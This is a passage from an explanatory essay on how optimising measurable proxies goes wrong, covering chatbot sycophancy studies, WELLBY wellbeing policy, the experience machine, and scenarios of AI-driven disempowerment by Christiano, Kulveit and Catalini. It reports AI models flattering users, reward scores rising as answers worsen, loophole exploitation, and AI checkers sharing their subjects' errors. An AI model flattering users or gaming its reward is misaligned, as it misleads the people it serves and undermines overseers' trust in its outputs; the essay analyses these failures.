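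OpenAI also changed its training. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) reports that the technical documentation for GPT-5, released later in 2025, describes a reward signal aimed at sycophancy. AP's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* reports that none of the companies commented directly on Cheng and colleagues' study when it appeared in March 2026, but that Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their recent work on reducing sycophancy. The researchers have found that even telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" makes it more critical.

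Newer models do very well on the simplest tests, such as whether they abandon a correct answer when the user objects. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found no sycophancy in 22 of 24 combinations of model, prompting method and test. Social sycophancy was harder to eliminate. On a sample of ten prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, accepted the user's framing of a dispute half the time under ordinary prompting. Ten prompts are too few for a reliable rate, but the contrast is plausible because a developer can check a model's answer against a known fact much more easily than against the truth about a quarrel.

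Opinions differ on the overall trend. Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, on the Russian site TechInsider, reports on a Stanford study of how the known weaknesses of language models have changed. Almost half disappeared within about 16 months on average, but three grew worse, including sycophancy. TechRadar's *'ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless'* found ChatGPT's users divided in September 2026. In TechRadar's own informal test, the chatbot agreed only in part that social media had made people happier. Given the opposite opinion in a new conversation, it replied "Broadly, yes."

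Sycophancy scores can also depend on how people access the model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares the answers that four companies' models give to the same prompts in chat apps and through programming interfaces. It scores the answers with another language model, a version of GPT-4o, so its measure of sycophancy is also a proxy with unknown faults.

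*FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, for sycophancy in longer conversations. Failure rates ranged from 26 per cent (Grok 4.6) to 64 per cent (Gemini 3.8 Flash), and five of the eight models failed in roughly half of cases or more. These rates are not comparable with those in Cheng and colleagues' study, because the tests and scoring are different, but they show that developers had not solved the problem of sycophancy by the autumn of 2026.

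*FIGS* also tested for the opposite fault, being cold to a user who needed warmth. Seven of the eight models rarely showed it. Adding an instruction to put accuracy first sharply reduced sycophancy in every model, from 64 to 7 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 27 to 3 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, and most of the remaining failures were mild. A developer who measured only sycophancy would have seen this improvement but missed an increase in coldness in all eight models, from 5.5 to 42 per cent for Gemini and from 1 to 16 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

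Less sycophancy does not always come with more coldness, though, or the reverse. Without the instruction, Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra were almost equally sycophantic, at 26 and 27 per cent, but Grok was cold in 26 per cent of the relevant tests and GPT-6 Astra in only 1 per cent.

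## Measured happiness as the goal itself

Clicks and thumbs-up ratings record what people liked at one moment, which can differ a lot from how well their lives are going. A government can ask people directly about their lives. Many surveys now include a question such as "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", which people answer on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). If the answers are accurate enough, raising these scores might be a much safer aim than raising clicks.

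### The case for judging policy by life satisfaction

*A Happy Choice* (Frijters, Clark and colleagues, 2019) argues for making measured happiness the goal itself. Richard Layard, a co-author and economist at the London School of Economics, was already writing about satisfaction and public policy in 1980. The paper points out that people in the West have assumed for about 300 years that the state should make its population happier, yet governments mostly pursue narrower targets such as economic growth, exam results or numbers of police officers.

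The best feature of life satisfaction as a measure is that each person decides what counts, such as quiet or money. The question is easy to ask, and only about 1 per cent of people leave it blank.

People's answers to survey questions about happiness contain real information. They agree fairly well with what friends, relatives and interviewers say about the person. People who report low job satisfaction are more likely to quit later, and unhappy spouses are more likely to separate. People who report higher wellbeing also tend to live longer.

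Frijters and colleagues compare life satisfaction to the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which health services use to compare treatments. A QALY is a year of life adjusted for how healthy the person is. The first QALY measures came from surveys about imaginary illnesses, and critics spent decades improving them, but even the early versions made health spending more rational.

Taking life satisfaction seriously would change priorities. Using British survey data, researchers could explain only 19 per cent of the differences in life satisfaction between people. Diagnosed depression or anxiety accounted for 46 per cent of what they could explain, and household income for only 10 per cent. The researchers' best estimates are that recovering from depression raises life satisfaction by 0.71 points and that doubling household income raises it by 0.14.

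### Comparing two projects in WELLBYs

The unit for such comparisons is the WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year. One WELLBY is a change of one point in life satisfaction for one person for one year. Frijters and colleagues would rank all possible policies by the happiness they produce per pound and fund them from the top until the money ran out. A policy passes if

$$\frac{\text{extra WELLBYs}}{\text{net cost}} > \lambda,$$

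where $\lambda$ is the ratio for the last policy that the budget can cover.

Suppose a city has £10 million to spend on either a therapy service or a ten-hectare park. The gains per person in the table below come from Frijters and colleagues' list of estimates, and all the other numbers are invented.

| | Therapy service | Park |
|---|---|---|
| People who benefit | 3,000 who recover because of it | 20,000 who live within a kilometre |
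| Gain per person | 0.71 points | 0.031 points |
| Duration | 2 years | 20 years |
| WELLBYs | 4,260 | 12,400 |
| Cost | £10 million | £10 million |
| Savings on benefits and health care | £7 million | £0 |
| WELLBYs per £1 million of net cost | 1,420 | 1,240 |

The therapy service ranks above the park, but only because of the savings. Without them, it would produce 426 WELLBYs per £1 million, about a third as many as the park. The ranking would also reverse if the park lasted 23 years, or if the effect of green space were closer to the German estimate, which is about twice the British one.

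The calculation counts a barely noticeable gain for 20,000 people the same as a large gain for a few hundred. Frijters and colleagues acknowledge that improvements for miserable people may deserve extra weight, and suggest asking the public how much. Even without extra weights, the method avoids the Kaldor-Hicks test's bias towards people who can pay more.

### Where governments use the method

The UK is the clearest example. The Treasury published wellbeing guidance in 2021, and OECD's *The WELLBY Well‑being Valuation Method in the United Kingdom* gives the guidance's recommended value as £13,000 per WELLBY in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. According to the UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches*, the £10,000 figure is meant to be consistent with the official value of a QALY, and the £16,000 figure comes from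 research on what people would pay for more life satisfaction. At £13,000 each, the therapy service's WELLBYs would be worth about £55 million.

A 2022 government strategy estimated that raising life satisfaction in the least satisfied quarter of places to the UK average would be worth £57 billion to £92 billion, which implies about 5.7 million WELLBYs. The Scottish Government has used the method to value the satisfaction people gain from moving into work, on top of their wages.

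But the UK has adopted the WELLBY only to price certain benefits, which is much less than Frijters and colleagues want. The current edition of the UK government's *The Green Book* (2026), which departments must follow when they propose significant spending, lists wellbeing among several ways to value things that have no market price. It tells officials that no single summary figure can settle whether a proposal is good value. It also tells them not to use such figures to compare proposals with different objectives, which seems to rule out choosing between a therapy service and a park using the method in the table.

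Researchers outside government make bolder comparisons. The Happier Lives Institute's *The WELLBY* ranks 31 policies in high-income countries by cost per WELLBY. The mental health programmes save more than they cost, while policies like Britain's Winter Fuel Allowance, which helps pensioners with heating bills, cost more than $100,000 per WELLBY. A 2024 report by LSE researchers, described in P4NE's *LSE’s Wellbeing Value for Money initiative*, calls for ministers to use this kind of analysis to set spending priorities.

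The method has spread slowly elsewhere. One member of the World Wellbeing Panel, a group of experts, searched the websites of the statistics bureaus of Australia, India, China, France, Germany and the United States and found no mention of the word "wellby". The member thought the method was little used outside the UK and New Zealand. Even in Britain, the What Works Centre for Wellbeing, which Frijters and colleagues expected to collect the evidence, closed in April 2024, according to a notice on Hey's *Summary of HM Treasury's Green Book* (2021).

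### People use the scale differently

In *Self-reported wellbeing indicators are a valuable complement to traditional economic indicators* (2019), Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues replied to Frijters and colleagues. They want governments to collect self-reported wellbeing data but don't think the measures are ready to guide policy on equal terms with traditional economic indicators.

A point on a happiness scale may not mean the same thing to everyone. Some people avoid extreme answers and others like them, so a move from 5 to 6 could reflect a large improvement for one person and a small one for another. Somebody who already answers 10, the maximum, cannot report an improvement. Researchers have tried to correct for differences in how people use the scale by asking everyone to rate the same imaginary lives, which should reveal who scores generously, but some economists have criticised this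 method.

Frijters and colleagues can reply that surveys regularly find higher satisfaction among healthy, employed and partnered people, which they would not if people's scores were not comparable at all. Randomised trials also help, because random assignment puts generous and cautious scorers in both groups.

This is a good answer to differences in personal style, but it works less well when a programme changes how people use the scale. For example, therapy might teach patients to describe their lives more kindly, and their scores would rise by more than their wellbeing. Separate trials of a therapy service and a park would also involve different kinds of people, so comparing them would still depend on a point meaning roughly the same to both groups.

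### What one question misses

Benjamin and colleagues mainly object that a single question does not capture everything people care about. In an earlier experiment, some of these researchers gave people imaginary choices, such as between a job with more pay and one that allowed more sleep. They asked people which option would make them happier and which they would choose. The answers usually matched, but sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status also helped to explain the choices.

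Frijters and colleagues read the same experiment more favourably. More than a quarter of people chose against their own predicted happiness in only one of 17 scenarios. Predicted happiness alone explained 38 per cent of the variation in choices, and adding 11 other aspects of life raised this only to 41 per cent.

The point about predicting choices is fair, but setting budgets requires knowing how much of one good thing people would give up for another. Benjamin and his co-authors tested this with 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospital training programmes they wanted to join. They estimated the students' trade-offs between features of the programmes from the actual rankings, and again from how happy or satisfied the students expected to be. The two sets of estimates typically differed by 60 per cent or more. The rankings were real and carefully considered decisions,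 so the difference is harder to dismiss as carelessness.

The students' rankings would differ from their own predictions of satisfaction only if they wanted something besides satisfaction or made a mistake in ranking, even if those predictions were wrong. This answers a defender who could object that the students may have predicted badly, whereas WELLBY estimates come from people who have lived through the change.

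The best estimate that Frijters and colleagues found of how income affects life satisfaction comes from a study of 3,362 Swedish lottery winners, in which 10 per cent more lifetime income raised satisfaction by 0.04 points. At that rate, someone on £30,000 a year would gain 0.04 points from another £3,000 a year, so a full point would be worth £75,000 a year to them, nearly six times the Treasury's figure. The usual British estimates of income's effect are smaller and imply that a point is worth £150,000 a year or more.

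Few people would pay anything like this, so either they overestimate what money will do for them, or the survey question gives too little weight to what money buys, or both. Benjamin and colleagues favour the second explanation, because people given hypothetical choices chose the higher income more often than they expected it to make them happier.

A policy target would make such errors worse. *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart’s Law*, a blog post by Miles Kimball, explains how in a passage that he and his co-authors left out of the published reply. If people's answers give too little weight to the future or to foreigners, a government that maximises life satisfaction may spend too little on education or foreign aid. This could happen even with the best intentions, because a limited budget forces the government to look for the cheapest ways to raise the score. It could be sure that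 the target would not backfire only if it knew that the score can never rise while overall wellbeing falls.

Frijters and colleagues estimate, with high confidence, that an extra year of compulsory schooling in the UK lowers life satisfaction by a lasting 0.03 points. A government that cared only about WELLBYs per pound would shorten compulsory schooling, which would also save money. Perhaps that would be right, but education also affects what people understand, how they vote and what they can do for others, and most of these effects would not show up in their own life satisfaction.

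Defenders of life satisfaction can reply that exam results and economic growth miss even more. Frijters and colleagues also treat life satisfaction as provisional, and want an open process in which researchers can propose better measures. This is a strong defence against people who would keep today's targets, but it doesn't show that life satisfaction is better, because a broad measure with badly wrong weights can lead to worse decisions than a narrow one whose limits everybody knows.

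Benjamin and colleagues would rather ask many questions and combine the answers in an index,

$$\text{index} = \sum_j m_j w_j,$$

where $w_j$ is a person's answer about aspect $j$ of life, such as health or purpose, and $m_j$ is how much that person values a little more of it compared with the other aspects. Further survey questions about trade-offs supply the values of $m_j$. The researchers began with more than 100 possible questions and expanded the list to over 2,000 aspects of life, which they hope to reduce to a manageable number.

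An index of this kind is expensive and hard to explain to voters. It is also accurate only for small changes, since somebody who has just gained a lot of free time will value the next hour less. A government that used it to make large changes would have to keep remeasuring the weights.

### Adaptation and cheap satiation

People often get used to changes in their lives. When they win the lottery or become disabled, their reported satisfaction changes a lot at first and then moves part of the way back. If satisfaction depends on how life compares with what people expected, lowering expectations can raise the score without improving anything else.

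In *Utopia?*, Frischmann and Selinger suggest that the cheapest way to make many people perfectly happy is to set their expectations so low that a technical system can easily meet them. They call the result "cheap satiation".

The WELLBY rule would not prevent it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose repairing a damp housing estate costs £10 million and raises the satisfaction of 5,000 tenants by 0.2 points for ten years. That is 10,000 WELLBYs at £1,000 each. A £100,000 campaign to persuade the tenants that damp is normal raises their satisfaction by 0.1 points for two years, which is 1,000 WELLBYs at £100 each. The campaign is ten times as cost-effective, so a government following the rule would fund it first.

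Benjamin and colleagues cite research showing that American women reported less happiness in 2006 than in 1972, although their lives had improved on many objective measures. One possible explanation is that people came to expect more of women, and those expectations were harder to meet. A government that judged the period by happiness scores alone would have concluded that women had become worse off.

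The best reply to this worry is that adaptation has limits. Frijters and colleagues report that people stop minding a new wind turbine near their home within about five years, and that the lift in happiness from hosting the Olympic Games disappears within a year. But people adapt only partly to unemployment, and the effects of poor physical health and depression seem to be permanent. An advertising campaign is unlikely to relieve chronic pain, so a government that wanted high scores would still have to deal with many real problems.

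Defenders can also accept adaptation. If people really stop minding wind turbines, that is a reason to build them. This is reasonable when people's feelings have changed, but Benjamin and colleagues note that some adaptation seems to be only a change in how people answer the question. The tenants might call themselves satisfied because they no longer believe anyone will fix the damp.

A government could ban policies that raise measured happiness by lowering people's expectations. Most people would probably support such a ban, but their support would mean that they want something more than a high happiness score.

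### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick uses the experience machine to test whether happiness would be enough as a goal even if the feelings were real and the measurement perfect. Neuropsychologists could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank. You would choose the experiences in advance and then forget choosing them. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life.

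Nozick thought that most people would refuse to plug in, and that they would be right to. He used this against hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experience makes a life go well or badly. If hedonism were true, a machine offering better experiences than ordinary life would offer a better life. If plugging in would still be a mistake, something besides experience must matter. Nozick suggested that people want to actually do things, not just have the experience of doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

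Measures of life satisfaction have the same gap. Somebody in the tank who believed they had a loving family and a successful career would probably answer 9 or 10. So would a person outside it whose husband was secretly planning to leave. Frijters and colleagues are right that the question lets people judge their lives by their own standards, but people apply those standards to what they believe about their lives, which may be false.

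Hedonists can reply that people who refuse to enter the experience machine may not be accepting the terms of the example. They may worry that the machine will break or that its owners will mistreat them, and neither worry is about whether reality matters. Hedonists can also explain why people value achievement and friendship for their own sake. People who do this usually end up happier than people who chase pleasure directly, so the habit is useful, and it could easily persist in an imaginary case where it no longer helps.

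Experiments have raised a different doubt, that many people may refuse the machine simply because they are attached to the life they have. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the example by asking students to imagine learning that they had always been in a machine and could now leave. Only about half wanted to leave when he told them nothing about their real life, and the great majority preferred to stay when he told them they were really in prison. Dan Weijers reported in 2014 that most students refused Nozick's original offer, but that a slight majority favoured the machine when they were judging for a stranger to whom neither life was more familiar.

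These results weaken the argument that relies on how many people refuse the experience machine. They don't rescue hedonism, because attachment to the familiar can't explain why about half of De Brigard's students would give up the only life they knew for an unknown one whose main attraction was that it was real. Nozick also needs to show only that reality matters to some extent, which is compatible with people giving it up to avoid prison.

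The experiments give Frischmann and Selinger another reason to worry. If people tend to stay with what they know, hardly anyone may object once everyone lives inside the kind of machine the two fear. People's satisfaction with such a world would then be weak evidence that it was good for them.

### Hibbard and Yudkowsky on machines that make people happy

In the early 2000s, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building superintelligent machines to make people happy. Simpler machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness from people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then use what those machines had learned as the basic values of more powerful machines, which would be rewarded when people were happy.

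*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) recounts an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. He asked how an AI built to maximise happiness would judge whether it had succeeded. Happy people tend to smile, so it might count smiling faces. The most efficient way to raise that count would be to fill the universe with tiny smileys, built molecule by molecule from whatever material was available.

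Hibbard answered that this assumed an absurdly poor version of his idea. He argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a system that recognised human emotion better than people do, and that a picture of a smiley would not fool it. Heylighen writes that Hibbard and others thought confusing happiness with smileys could hardly be a sign of intelligence.

Yudkowsky replied that the machine's intelligence would not help. Engineers train a recogniser on examples, and all their examples of smiles would come from ordinary human faces. Many rules fit those examples equally well, and some would also give high scores to things no engineer had thought of. A superintelligent machine might understand that its makers had meant something else, but it would still pursue whatever the recogniser scored highly.

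Hibbard was right about the example, since even today's chatbots can easily tell a smiley from a happy person. Yudkowsky's general point is stronger than his example. A model can recognise happiness in ordinary cases much more easily than it can stay accurate when its scores guide a search for the highest-scoring thing that could exist. Gao and colleagues found a mild version of this problem, in which their reward models' scores kept rising as the answers got worse.

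Hibbard's answer also leaves a problem that better recognition cannot solve. A flawless recogniser would assign the highest happiness scores to people who were blissfully happy in Nozick's tanks, and those scores would be accurate.

Heylighen doubts that such a machine is possible. He argues that language models learn human values as well as knowledge from human writing, and that no computer could work out a complete score for every outcome in the real world. In his view, living well means keeping many things within acceptable limits, so nobody should try to maximise one number. This is good advice for designers, but it doesn't rule out the danger, because a system can maximise an incomplete score without computing a complete one. Heylighen accepts that AI systems already exploit loopholes in their rewards.

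### Flourishing metrics for AI

A proposal from 2026 tries to avoid these problems by measuring more of what makes a life good. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, want companies and governments to judge AI by its effect on six kinds of wellbeing: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. They would combine surveys with records such as injuries, debt, volunteering and air quality. They then define the "Return on Flourishing" as

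$$\text{RoF} = \frac{\Delta F}{C},$$

where $\Delta F$ is the change in a weighted total of the six scores and $C$ is the cost.

This looks much like WELLBYs per pound, but Ruan and colleagues criticise the WELLBY because a single satisfaction score can hide a decline in one part of life. A weighted total can also hide such a decline. Suppose all six scores start at 60 and have equal weight. If the financial score rises to 96 and the relational score falls to 30, the average still rises to 61.

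Ruan and colleagues therefore add conditions. Under these, a company should normally expand its use of an AI system only if the total return is positive, no important dimension falls below an agreed minimum, no affected group suffers an unacceptable loss, the result holds under reasonable changes to the weights, and no feasible alternative does better. In their imaginary example, a firm's new AI tools raise output by 15 per cent and cut errors by 12 per cent, but staff lose autonomy, security and meaning in their work. The firm would have to redesign the jobs before expanding its use of the tools.

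They also point to the Flourishing AI Benchmark, a test of chatbots' answers that combines its scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies scores instead of adding them. In the example with six scores, the geometric mean would fall from 60 to about 58, so the collapse in the relationships score would at least count as a loss.

The proposal handles some of the earlier objections better than life satisfaction does. Persuading tenants to accept damp would not improve records of their health. People in experience machines would score badly on civic participation and time spent with others, however happy they felt. Differences in how people use a scale would still affect the surveys, but not the records.

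The records can be ambiguous, though. Ruan and colleagues admit that more sick leave can mean either that people's health is worse or that they find it easier to take time off. They list divorce rates as an indicator of relationships, but a rise in divorce may mean that more people can afford to leave a violent marriage. Some indicators would also be easy to game. Ruan and colleagues suggest tracking the percentage of people who practise mindfulness, which an employer could raise to 100 by making everyone attend a weekly session.

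Somebody also has to choose the six dimensions and their weights. A contented person with no interest in spirituality would count as lacking something, whereas the life-satisfaction question would record that person's own judgement. Ruan and colleagues want the public and affected groups to help set the weights and minimums. This should help, but a majority can still be wrong about what is good for a particular person.

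The proposal is so far untested. Ruan and colleagues say that they have not calibrated the weights or run a field trial, and that their measure is not ready to serve as a reward for an AI system. Yet they also propose that AI systems should eventually maximise

$$R = \alpha \Pi + \beta F,$$

where $\Pi$ is profit, engagement or output, $F$ is flourishing, and $\beta$ grows as AI makes goods more abundant. This formula contains none of their five conditions. Training a system to maximise it would reward any trade that raises the total, including the one that halved the relational score, unless developers built the conditions in separately.

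## Scenarios in which proxies steer a whole society

Amazon scrapped its token rankings within months, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days. A society-wide loss would be harder to correct. It would require many institutions to push their proxies too far at about the same time, and people to either miss the damage or lack the power to stop it. Several writers argue that AI makes this combination likely, though they disagree about how it would happen.

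### Christiano: what trial and error can reach

In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) opens with the example of persuading a voter called Bob to vote for Alice. Someone trying to do this can test different arguments and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob's behaviour and search it for the best approach. Someone who wants to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants has to understand the question and can't rely on these methods, because no quick result shows whether the help was good.

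Christiano also notes that reported crimes are easier to measure than prevented crimes, and wealth on paper is easier to measure than real control over resources. Measurable goals are already easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure. Machine learning widens this gap because it can try far more strategies than people can, and institutions that use it already favour what they can count.

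At first the proxies work. Companies earn profits by giving customers what they want, and police forces reduce complaints by preventing crime. Eventually companies profit mostly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police forces hide their failures and suppress complaints. Even shareholders lose out, because when they try to use their growing profits to change the world, their advisers merely persuade them that they have succeeded.

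For a while, people recognise these problems, improve the proxies and ban the worst abuses. But as the economy gets more complicated, people can no longer work out the fixes on their own. They use machine learning for this too, which again requires something to measure, perhaps over a longer period. Eventually, millions of systems resist any large fix that would lower their scores.

Christiano doubts there would be a clear moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. Populist movements might demand reform without knowing what to change. Educated people would disagree in good faith, partly because people really would be getting richer. This slow failure requires only that AI systems do what their training rewarded. He separately discusses a more sudden danger from AI systems that seek influence for themselves.

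The essay contains no data, and a later reviewer agrees with commenters that it has few concrete details. But its main mechanism is plausible and resembles the earlier example of the employer who selected so strictly that only clerical errors got through. A police force that tests ten ideas will probably find that some honest patrol scheme does best, but testing a million makes it more likely to find a clever way of discouraging complaints.

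### Kulveit and colleagues: when institutions stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start by asking why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. Their answer is partly that people control these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly that the systems depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

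On this view, GDP has been a decent proxy for human welfare largely because people earn and spend most of it. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. Suppose AI triples output from 100 to 300 while labour's share falls from 60 to 10 per cent. Total wages would halve, from 60 to 30. Shares or state payments could make up the difference, but people's income would then depend on ownership or politics rather than on demand for their work.

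Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to governments. In "rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, rulers need taxpayers less and can more easily ignore them. Taxes on AI profits could have a similar effect. Automated police and armies would remove another check on rulers, because human soldiers can refuse orders. In culture, ideologies that badly harmed the communities holding them tended to disappear along with those communities, but that limit would no longer apply if AI systems could keep an ideology going by themselves. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes on the paper, calls this a great point.

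A remedy in one area can create a weakness in another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income, people can eat, but they depend on a government that no longer needs them. Companies that grew rich by replacing workers can also lobby against limits on doing so.

Competition drives the process. A company that insists on human decisions will be slower than its rivals, and a country that does so may lose economic and military power. AI labour is also exempt from many of the taxes and safety rules that apply to human labour. People who expect automation also have less reason to spend years learning a skill. All this could happen even if every AI system follows its instructions.

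In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are comfortable, perhaps richer than today, but have little say over where society goes. In the more severe one, AI systems outcompete humans for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs.

The comparison with oil states is suggestive, but it has exceptions. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, and rich countries pay generous pensions to people who no longer work. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and that pensioners live in countries whose governments still need everyone else. These cases show that established rights can outlast a government's need for some of its citizens, but not what happens when it needs hardly any of them.

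### Catalini and colleagues: cheap to do, expensive to check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, formally model the difference between measurable and unmeasurable work. They argue that automation used to depend on whether a task was routine, and now depends on whether anybody can measure the result. In their model, AI takes over measurable work, however much education it once required, and the scarce task becomes checking what no metric captures.

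Each task has a cost of automating it, $c_A$, and a cost of having a person check the result, $c_H$:

$$c_A(i) = \frac{i}{K}, \qquad c_H(i) = w\,\frac{t(i)}{S}.$$

Here $i$ runs from 0 to 1 and ranks tasks by how hard they are to automate, $K$ is computing power and accumulated knowledge, $w$ is the wage, $S$ is the checker's experience, and $t(i)$ is how long a mistake takes to show. A compiler reveals some programming errors in milliseconds, whereas a bad investment may take years to fail, so checking an investment costs far more. Firms automate a task if $c_A$ is below the wage, and can afford to check it if $c_H$ is below a budget $B$.

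For example, let $w = 1$, $B = 0.5$, $K = 0.5$ and $S = 8$, and suppose that delays are spread evenly from 0 to 10 regardless of task difficulty. Firms then automate the easier half of all tasks. They can afford to check any task with a delay below 4, which is 40 per cent of tasks.

| | Automated | Automated and affordable to check | Automated but too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 20% | 30% |
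| $K$ doubles | 100% | 40% | 60% |
| Experience then halves | 100% | 20% | 80% |

Catalini and colleagues expect experience to fall for two reasons. First, junior staff become experts by doing routine work, and AI is taking over that work. They cite Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), who found a 16 per cent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated where firms used AI to replace work rather than to assist with it. Second, experts help to automate their own jobs, because each correction they make can become training data.

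In the model, harmful output is the volume of AI work multiplied by the share that nobody reliably checks and by how far the AI has drifted from what people intended. If that drift is a tenth, 6 per cent of the AI's work in the table is harmful after $K$ doubles, and 8 per cent once experience has halved. Skipping the checks can be profitable for a firm because it keeps the savings while other people bear much of the risk.

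One example from Catalini and colleagues is an AI tutor that scores well on engagement and student satisfaction by giving pupils the answers instead of letting them struggle. If enough products are like this, the result is what they call a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output rises sharply while people get less of what they wanted.

The pessimistic result depends on the assumption that $K$ lowers the cost of automating but not the cost of human checking. Catalini and colleagues also take the wage, the checking budget and the growth of computing power as given rather than estimating them. If better tools halved every delay in the example, firms could afford to check 80 per cent of tasks instead of 40. Catalini and colleagues list such tools among the forces that could prevent a hollow economy. The model is therefore best read as a warning about what happens if checking fails to keep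 up with automation, rather than a prediction that it will fail.

### A route through changing preferences

*Utopia?*, by Frischmann and Selinger, gives several overlapping explanations of how people might come to live inside a distributed experience machine, including a slippery slope, "engineered complacency" and "trillions of perfectly rational choices". Each decision to adopt a technology makes sense to the person making it. As people get used to the technology and its purposes, their beliefs and values shift, until perhaps nobody would object. This scenario requires neither superhuman AI nor obsolete workers.

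Whereas people in the other scenarios lose the power to get what they want, people in this one may still get it, but only because the system has helped to change their preferences.

| Scenario | What spreads the proxy | Do people notice the loss? | Can they reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Better optimisers win, and states that slow down fall behind | Vaguely, with no agreed moment of failure | For a while, by repairing proxies |
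| Kulveit and colleagues | Firms and states that rely on people lose to those that don't | Perhaps, but prosperity can hide it | Not once people have lost their leverage |
| Catalini and colleagues | Firms profit from unchecked work while others bear the risk | Often only after a long delay | Yes, if checking keeps pace and expertise survives |
| Frischmann and Selinger | Convenience, helped by social and employers' expectations | Less and less, as preferences adapt | Always in principle, but they may not want to |

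### Does competition spread bad proxies?

The cases so far suggest that competition discourages companies from using a bad proxy when they pay for the damage themselves. Padded token counts raised Meta's and Amazon's own bills, so both had a good reason to stop rewarding them.

Competition helps much less when others bear the harm. Facebook weakened a change that reduced posts users considered "bad for the world" because the change led people to open the app less often. Users also prefer chatbots that flatter them, and when a user asks about a quarrel with a friend, the friend doesn't rate the answer. These cases support Catalini and colleagues' premise that firms will skip checks when others bear the risk. They give weaker support to a general claim that competition makes every institution optimise the wrong thing.

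In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for leaving out the people who would fight back. He argues that they include only feedback that makes matters worse and treat the public almost as onlookers. English textile workers destroyed power looms in 1811–12, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 the American screenwriters' union went on strike and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier machine-breakers.

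He also expects AI to spread differently from place to place, and in some places to change direction or reverse. The European Union has stricter AI laws than the United States and stronger traditions of job protection and social security, and China's government tightly controls companies and public debate.

Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, though fairly briefly. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and AI could remove that need. The machine-breakers did not stop mechanisation, and Jedlička himself says the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. His examples show that people resist new technology, but they don't show that this resistance usually succeeds.

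Differences between countries are a better objection, but Kulveit and colleagues also answer it. They fear that if only some countries limit AI, the most powerful economies could end up being those whose people have the least influence. A few years of differing AI laws are too little evidence to tell whether a cautious country would fall so far behind that it had to abandon its caution.

Another of Jedlička's arguments, however, supports the pessimists. He argues that early choices can become very expensive to undo, even when they were not the best ones, and cites the Gauge Act of 1846, which settled Britain's dispute over the width of railway tracks. A proxy that organisations have written into their contracts, software and laws could last for similar reasons.

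Jedlička is right, though, that a scenario without serious opposition is incomplete. Opposition could lead to better rules or to violent conflict. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI might cause a social upheaval before such AI exists.

### Would people notice?

People notice sudden failures they can see for themselves, as with the GPT-4o update, but slow effects on a whole society are much harder to establish. Facebook has ranked posts for well over a decade, and researchers still disagree about whether such ranking makes politics more hostile, which is roughly the uncertainty Christiano described.

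Many people already worry about AI, and surveys that Jedlička cites show that the public is divided on jobs, trust and governance. This is weak evidence against Christiano, because he expected many people to have a vague sense that something was wrong. In a later post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit reports that thoughtful people who engage with other arguments about AI risk are surprisingly reluctant to engage with the argument about gradual disempowerment. He calls his account subjective, and people may also avoid an argument because they find it unconvincing.

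More hopefully, capable AI might make hard-to-measure things easier to judge. Bob could ask a model to explain the evidence on Alice's policies and point out where his own aims conflict. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (2019) identifies an important premise of the scenario it critiques: the gap between easy and hard goals must be much larger for machine learning than for people and their institutions. For everyday tasks, this premise looks more doubtful now than it did in 2019, because a language model can follow an instruction such as "be tactful" without anyone first turning tact into a formula.

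A METR survey provides some evidence on the other side. The technical workers surveyed reported a bigger gain in speed than in the value of their work. If they were right, the easily measured part of their work improved more than the part that mattered, although people are poor judges of both.

Bob's adviser also learned from something measurable. If its developers trained it on users' approval, it may make him feel well informed without informing him. A second model could check the first, but this helps much less if both make the same mistakes. Catalini and colleagues expect AI checkers to resemble the systems they check, and warn that this would create false confidence. Researchers can test how similar the two models' errors are, and the similarity probably varies a lot between tasks.

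### Could people still go back?

Institutions have dropped bad measures before. Central banks gave up most of their money-supply targets, and YouTube stopped ranking videos by clicks. Christiano accepts that such repairs would work for a while. In the central bank and YouTube cases, though, people could compare the measure with something else they cared about, and those in charge could still change the measure.

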